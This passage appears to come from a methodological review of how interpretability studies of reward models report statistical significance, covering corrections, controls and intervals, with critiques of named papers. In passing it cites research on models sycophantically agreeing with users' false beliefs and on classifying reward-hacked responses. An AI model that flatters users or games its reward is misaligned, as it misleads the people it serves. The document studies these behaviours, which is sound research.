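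where $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen from earlier data. The interval contains every $m$ for which the money is still below 20.

Asiaee tested sets of GPT-2 attention heads on the same name-completion task, measuring how much of the correct behavior returned when the heads' activations were restored in a corrupted prompt. A set of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Betting intervals needed 102 prompts to show that the true average was at least 90%, while simpler intervals that ignore the variance of the data needed 1,875. After 2,000 prompts, the margins were about 0.005 for the betting intervals and 0.070 for the simpler ones.

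These methods need outcomes within a fixed range, but reward scores have no fixed range. A simple fix is to convert the change in score into a Bradley–Terry preference probability, $\sigma(r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{original}})$, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 if the edit leaves the score unchanged.

Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction for now when scanning many components, and names e-BH as the next step. With 16,384 features, Bonferroni means the money has to reach 327,680 dollars instead of 20, but this takes only about four times as many responses.

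In a separate experiment with a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the original network with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, while swapping internal activations between images. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both estimates can be correct, so someone still has to decide which edits are relevant to the claim, and a confidence sequence can't settle that.

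### Hidden effects and artificial ones

When features are redundant, ablating one at a time can miss a real effect, as with the two URL features, and using more prompts will only give a more precise estimate of zero. Nadaf suggests that redundancy also explains the weak correlations in Skywork and ArmoRM, because other pathways can easily compensate when the model outputs a single score.

Ablating features together can reveal such effects, but 16,384 features make about 134 million pairs, so the researcher has to choose which groups to test. A reasonable start is to group features whose activations are strongly correlated.

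Edits can also create effects that never occur in normal use. The layers after an edit were trained on hidden states from real text. If an edit produces a hidden state unlike those, the score may change because the later layers respond erratically to unfamiliar input. Asiaee cites earlier work on a subtler version of this problem, in which patching a direction appears to work because it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural text.

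Nadaf's library checks for this by measuring how far the edited hidden state is from those of ordinary responses, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the coordinates vary together. A distant edit is suspect if it has a large effect, but probably harmless if it has little. Estimating this distance for a 4,096-coordinate hidden state requires more than 4,096 responses or a simplifying assumption about how the coordinates vary. It is also sensible to keep steering within the feature's observed range and to compare its effect with that of steering along random directions of the same length.

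For a reward model, the safest design probably combines edits to the text with edits to the activations. Suppose adding a citation to an answer raises the score by 1.2 points on average, but by only 0.9 points when the researcher ablates the citation feature in both versions of each answer. The feature then seems to account for about 0.3 points of the effect. Both texts are natural, and an ablation that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change this estimate. Redundant features could still partly compensate for the ablated one, so 0.3 may be an underestimate.

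## How papers report significance

The methods described so far need only a table of activations and scores. Six studies illustrate what researchers report in practice. Four of them, Shi et al., Zhang et al., Sun et al., and Riggs and Brinkmann, have already appeared in this report. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a small reward model from SAE directions in a chatbot's hidden state. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) investigates what language models learned from feedback during training. These six studies were hand-picked, so they can't show how common any practice is.

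| Study | Candidate features | Features kept | Data used to choose them | Data used to test them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 16,384 | 32 | About 102,000 preference pairs | 40 pairs, for one feature |
| Zhang and colleagues | 65,536 | 1 | Safety part of RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | At least 86,762 | 256 | 1,000 pairs per task | Held-out pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,310,720 in ten layers | 10 | 500 synthetic pairs | RM-Bench |
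| Riggs and Brinkmann | About 197,000 in six layers | A few groups | 2,000 pairs with large score gaps | Handwritten prompts |
| Marks and colleagues | Features in five layers | Those GPT-4 calls relevant | Texts that activate them | 1,000 completions per model |

Two of these counts are derived from other figures in the papers. Zhang et al. give the dictionary size as 16 times the hidden size, which is 65,536 for their larger model. Liu et al. don't give a dictionary size, but one of their listed features is numbered 86761, which implies at least that many features.

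None of the six papers corrects for the number of features searched or gives a confidence interval for a feature's effect, although for Marks et al. this claim covers only the main text. Most include a control or an intervention. The next table adds four reward studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Correction for the search | Control | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | None | 100 random features, for label ratings | One feature amplified |
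| Zhang and colleagues | None | Random encoder | One feature's weight changed |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Random directions | Held-out accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Subtracting the average activation difference | Ten features zeroed |
| Riggs and Brinkmann | None | Unrelated answers | Features ablated |
| Marks and colleagues | None | Untrained probe | Features ablated |
| Xu and colleagues | None, fixed top 1% | Random neurons and other probes | Neurons zeroed |
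| Nagilla and colleagues | None, fixed cut-off | General-purpose dictionary | Classifiers using words or length |
| Beigi and colleagues | Benjamini–Hochberg | 1,000 random sets of responses | Classifying hacked responses |
| Movva and colleagues | Bonferroni within each dataset | Random inactive features | Labels checked on held-out pairs |

### Rankings without a threshold

Most of these studies rank the features and keep a fixed number from the top. How much this matters depends on the sample. Shi and colleagues rank features by

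$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activations on chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from reaching the top by luck. A feature can score 0.59, the highest value in the study, only if its total activation is at least 1.44 times the average. With about 102,000 pairs as well, sampling error is probably a small problem here.

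A bigger problem is that the same two preference datasets were used to train the reward model, fine-tune the SAE and compute the scores for the ranking. A reward model separates chosen from rejected responses better on its training pairs than on new ones, so the contrasts may shrink on new data.

Chance matters more for Liu and colleagues, who compare how often each feature fires on good and bad responses in about 1,000 training pairs and keep the 128 features with the largest gaps in each direction. Even if none of 86,762 features were related to preference, the top 128 in each direction would have gaps of at least 4 percentage points, assuming each feature fired on 10% of responses and the responses were independent. The paper doesn't report the gaps, so readers can't compare them with this figure.

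Sun and colleagues search the most features with the fewest pairs, but their pairs are unusually closely matched. Each pair contains the same answer with and without Markdown formatting, so topic and wording can't explain a difference in activation. A feature that detects bold text should fire on nearly every answer with bold text and almost none of the plain versions, so 500 pairs are plenty to find it.

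### "Significantly" without a test

Shi and colleagues write that the 100 features with the strongest contrasts had "significantly higher" safety ratings than 100 random features, but they report no test. They also use "significantly" to describe the results of an experiment in which they removed suspect preference pairs and retrained the reward model. Removing 4% of the pairs gave a safety score of 94.20, compared with 92.97 when they removed random pairs.

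A significance test would probably have supported them here. They tried five removal rates, and all five scores with their method (93.06 to 94.20) are higher than all five with random removal (91.22 to 92.97). If the method made no difference and the ten runs were interchangeable, the probability of complete separation in either direction would be 2/252, or 0.008. One of the method's scores is 93.38 in one table of the paper and 92.86 in another, and using the lower value raises the probability to 0.016.

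Marks and colleagues report p-values. They trained language models to write positive continuations of film reviews, computing the reward from a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. They then trained a probe on SAE features and used Kendall's tau to compare its predictions with the word ratings. Tau is the share of word pairs that the probe orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

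| Model | Tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 |

The paper calls the first result "strongly significant", but after a Bonferroni correction for three models its p-value is 0.042, just under 0.05. The effect is also weak, because a tau of 0.093 means the probe orders about 55% of word pairs correctly. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.04, so the two Pythia models differ by only about one standard error. This is little evidence that the method works better on one model than the other, even though only one of the two results is significant.

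A second result is hard to reconcile with the first. For Pythia-160m, the probe gave the correct sign for 82.4% of positive words and 90.6% of negative words. If the list were half positive and half negative, these accuracies alone would normally produce a tau of about 0.35. Perhaps tau and the accuracies were computed on different words, or nearly all the words used for tau had the same sign. The main text doesn't give the number of words used for either.

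Some papers report a change in accuracy without the counts needed to test its significance. Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to the wrong answers in 200 questions, which lowered a reward model's accuracy to 61%. Zeroing politeness features raised it to 66%, a net gain of 10 questions. The paper doesn't report how many answers the edit corrected and how many it spoiled, though both counts would fit on one line. The two-sided p-value is 0.002 if the edit corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, but 0.10 if it corrected 20 and spoiled 10.

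### How well random features do

An accurate reward model built from selected features can seem to confirm the selection. Liu and colleagues include a control that shows how little the accuracy proves by itself:

| Input to the reward model | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

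Guessing would give 50%, so random directions achieve most of the improvement over chance. This isn't surprising, since a few hundred random projections preserve much of the information in a hidden state. Selection then recovers most of what they lose.

With test sets of roughly 1,000 pairs, the gaps between random and selected directions are about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.7 standard errors if the two versions make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes probably overlap, which would make the gaps more convincing. But the paper gives only one result for random directions on each task, and with a single random draw, the p-value formula from the randomised-network test cannot go below 0.5 for one task. Repeating the control with 100 draws would take little compute, because only the small reward head needs retraining.

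Zhang and colleagues replaced their trained SAE encoder with a random one of the same size, and the overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4. That drop looks larger than ordinary variation between runs, since a smaller version scored between 62.0 and 63.9 when they changed its dictionary size and sparsity. Still, the random version scored higher than two established reward models in the comparison. The layers below the encoder were also trained, so they could adapt to its random directions.

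A missing control can matter more than a missing p-value. In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues trained probes to separate good from bad versions of the same texts, and every probe was at least 99.8% accurate. They take this as evidence that the probes can recover what the models learned from feedback. But a language model had written the versions to differ in qualities such as toxicity, so probes trained on a model that never received feedback could probably separate them too. The main text doesn't report a probe on the models before fine-tuning.

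An earlier post by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues did make that comparison for feature labels. After they trained a small model to write positive film reviews, 21 of the 50 features they examined had labels about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 before training. An exact test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.14. The researchers concluded that these data couldn't show whether the model had learned the reward. They also suspected that the labels mentioned films so often because all the example texts were film reviews.

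### Correcting only the last step

A paper can apply a standard correction without correcting for the search. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tests whether the same attention heads are involved when a model evaluates a false statement and when it agrees with a user who believes one. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For each task, Pandey ranked all the heads in a model, between 208 and 5,120 of them, and kept roughly the square root of that number.

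Pandey then tested the shared heads with three kinds of intervention on each of six models and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the 18 comparisons. The correction does not account for the thousands of heads in the rankings.

This is less serious because the main claim is about the overlap between two lists, not any particular head. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for one task were also in the top 15 for the other. Two random lists of 15 from 208 heads would share about one on average, and the probability of sharing 13 is around $10^{-16}$. The two rankings used different questions, so luck in one sample can't have carried over to the other.

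The null hypothesis of random lists is the weak point, because some heads write large outputs whatever the task, so even unrelated tasks will share heads. As a control, Pandey replaced one task with a version that did not involve judging correctness, and 5 of the 15 heads still overlapped. Against random lists, even that overlap has a p-value of about 0.002. The drop from 13 shared heads to 5 is much better evidence than the tiny p-value for the original overlap. Pandey also shuffled heads within layers in eight models, which accounts for differences between layers but not for heads that are active in every task.

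Elsewhere in the paper, Pandey used an equivalence test to support the claim that training against sycophancy left the internal signal intact. This is the right kind of test for such a claim, and Pandey sensibly set the margin for what would count as no change in advance, at 0.05 AUC.

### Testing one feature from the list

One of Shi and colleagues' 32 features, number 3389, activates on refusals and on text that discourages violence. The researchers multiplied its activation by 5 in 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The average score of the chosen responses rose by 1.04 points in the safety pairs and by 0.02 in the chat pairs.

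The paper gives no reason for choosing this feature and no confidence interval for the effect. If the effect had a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs, the 95% interval would be about 0.6 to 1.5, so 20 pairs could be enough to show that the average effect is positive. The result for chat is less informative. Multiplying an activation of zero by 5 still gives zero, so any feature that rarely fires in ordinary chat would pass that part of the test.

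The more important omission is how the edit changed the scores of the rejected responses. The paper reports this change for only one pair, where it was zero. If the edit usually raised both scores in a pair equally, it would have no effect on preferences.

The work by Zhang and colleagues has a similar gap. They chose the feature with the strongest link to safety on one benchmark and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a second benchmark, scores rose for the chosen responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. Using a second benchmark is good practice, but the score in their model is a weighted sum of features, so changing a weight has to change the score wherever the feature fires. The experiment therefore tests where the feature fires.

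"Everything else" also combines the rejected responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts. If those rejected responses made up a tenth of the group and rose by one point, the group's average would rise by only 0.1. Plotting them separately would show whether the change helps the model prefer safer answers.

### Labels that disagree with the sign

Shi and colleagues' top feature, number 1472, scores +0.59, so it is more active in the chosen responses. Their rule therefore classifies it as a feature of safe behavior, but GPT-4o labeled it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

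The paper lists feature 11702 among the negative features, which should represent unsafe behavior, but both the human and GPT-4o descriptions of it are about avoiding harm and promoting respect.

Both mismatches could have innocent explanations. Feature 1472 might fire on refusals that name the harmful request, and feature 11702 might fire on preachy refusals of harmless requests. One of the printed examples for 11702 is a refusal to give video game tips. But GPT-4o's rating, which the researchers used to remove spurious features, couldn't have caught either mismatch. Its scale gives the top score of 5 to both unsafe content and refusals, so it tests only whether a feature is about safety, not whether it has the right sign.

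### How much the settings matter

If reasonable choices of layer, sample size or number of features give different results, an interval calculated for one setting will be too narrow, even if its formula is correct.

Sun and colleagues report more of this variation than most. They repeated their search on the reward model Skywork with different numbers of synthetic pairs, keeping ten features each time. The Hard questions are those where the wrong answer has better formatting than the right one:

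| Pairs used in the search | Features shared with the default ten | Change in accuracy on Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | +0.8 points |
| 100 | 6 | +1.4 points |
| 500 (default) | 10 | +9.2 points |
| 1,000 | 9 | +6.8 points |

The paper concludes that results with at least 100 pairs are comparable to the default, but on the Hard questions the improvement with 100 pairs is less than a sixth as large as with the default. The agreement between the results with 500 and 1,000 pairs is reassuring, though it would be more so if the two sets shared no pairs, and the paper doesn't say whether they overlap.

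They also tried choosing features on 500 pairs from RM-Bench, the benchmark they use for evaluation. Seven of the ten features were the same, and the improvement on Hard questions rose to 13.2 points. They present this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on synthetic data, but it is also double dipping, because they chose and tested the features on the same benchmark. The inflation may be small, since they selected for formatting and not for correct answers, but the features could still fit the benchmark's particular formatting style. Choosing them on half of RM-Bench and testing on the other half would remove this doubt.

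In their appendix, Shi and colleagues describe flipping the labels of the preference pairs that their features marked as most relevant to safety, retraining the reward model and measuring how far its safety score fell from 92.30. They repeated this with 11 alternative settings, changing the layer, the number of features, the dictionary size, the sparsity or the constant $C$.

With 0.5% of the labels flipped, the default setting had the lowest safety score of all 12, at 83.11. With 5% flipped, the default scored 71.76 and the 11 alternatives ranged from 63.38 to 80.14, with eight scoring lower than the default. Flipping 5% at random left the score at 92.84, so in every setting these features do find pairs that matter for safety. But concluding that one layer or dictionary size is best would be risky, because the paper has only one score per setting and part of the variation could be noise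 from retraining.

A feature's measured effect could also depend on which of several equivalent wordings the researcher chose for the prompts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes reward models that reverse their preferences after a paraphrase that preserves meaning, and its hypothesis is that they rely on predictive but brittle features.

### Does exploratory work need p-values?

A large effect that anyone can easily reproduce arguably doesn't need a p-value. Riggs and Brinkmann report no statistics, but some of their results are easy to believe. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer raises its score, and anyone with the reward model can check this in a minute.

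P-values might even do harm, because with enough prompts nearly any feature is significant, and a list of tiny p-values can make an exploratory search look like a confirmed theory. Early work also benefits from the freedom to change direction. Riggs and Brinkmann moved from one idea to the next, noticed that final punctuation was affecting their comparisons, and found that one feature for repeated text was not enough to explain the penalty for it. A fixed analysis plan could have hindered this work.

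I think this argument is right about p-values but doesn't excuse leaving out everything else. It works for claims that something exists, such as a phrase that raises the score, but not for claims about which features matter most, how many there are, or how often the method succeeds, because those depend on what the researcher tried and discarded. Riggs and Brinkmann partly deal with this by reporting failures, such as features for famous names and films that looked important in the search, though they couldn't use those features to write prompts that changed the score as expected. They added this to the main findings after a commenter asked about it.

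Statistics also help with weaker hits. The commenter who counted URLs in the training data also counted "I don't know", which appeared only in the rejected response 230 times and only in the chosen one 165 times. The rejected share is 58%, compared with 83% for URLs, and it's hard to judge by eye whether that could be chance. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the association is probably real, despite the 165 counterexamples.

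Exploratory results can mislead readers when they are presented as firm conclusions. Shi and colleagues call their experiment on feature 3389 preliminary, which is fair given that it used 40 pairs. But in the same appendix, they write that the experiment supports the feature's role as a safety mechanism "rather than a spurious correlated signal". A reader who saw only that claim would expect a much larger experiment.

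### What a paper could report

Many of the works discussed so far recommend or demonstrate some part of good reporting. Put together, they make a short list, which is applied here to the study by Sun and colleagues:

| What to report | Where the idea comes from | What the study has |
|---|---|---|
| The number of candidates and a correction for it | Wei and colleagues | The number, but no correction |
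| Separate data for choosing and measuring | Kriegeskorte and colleagues | Yes, except when features came from RM-Bench |
| Measured confounds | Wei and colleagues | Pairs with identical wording |
| Hits from a search with no signal | Pospelov and colleagues | Missing |
| The same edit on matched control features | *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | Missing |
| Intervals for the effects | Asiaee | Missing |
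| Results under other settings | Wei and colleagues | Sample size, data source and number of features |
| Labels tested on unseen texts and near misses | Lamsiyah and colleagues | Example texts only |

The missing search on data with no signal would be easy to run. It would involve randomly choosing which answer in each of the 500 pairs to label as the Markdown version, then ranking all 1,310,720 features again. If the ten features from the real search scored far above the best feature from hundreds of these reruns, chance could not explain their scores. I expect they would, because some of them respond so directly to asterisks and headings.

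To remove a feature, Sun and colleagues replace the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction of it, minus that feature. In the ten layers they searched, the reconstruction alone changes the reward score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. They mainly compare the edited reward model with the unedited one, so some of the change in accuracy could come from the reconstruction. Running the same edit with ten other features, matched for layer and firing rate, would separate the effect of the reconstruction from the effect of removing the chosen features.

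Intervals would help most with the overall result. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard questions and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones, where the right answer has the better formatting. Both changes are large and have the same sign in every model. Average accuracy over all questions rose in four models and fell in two, for a mean gain of about 0.45 points. The true gain could easily be zero, so without an interval readers can't tell whether the edit improves the reward models overall.
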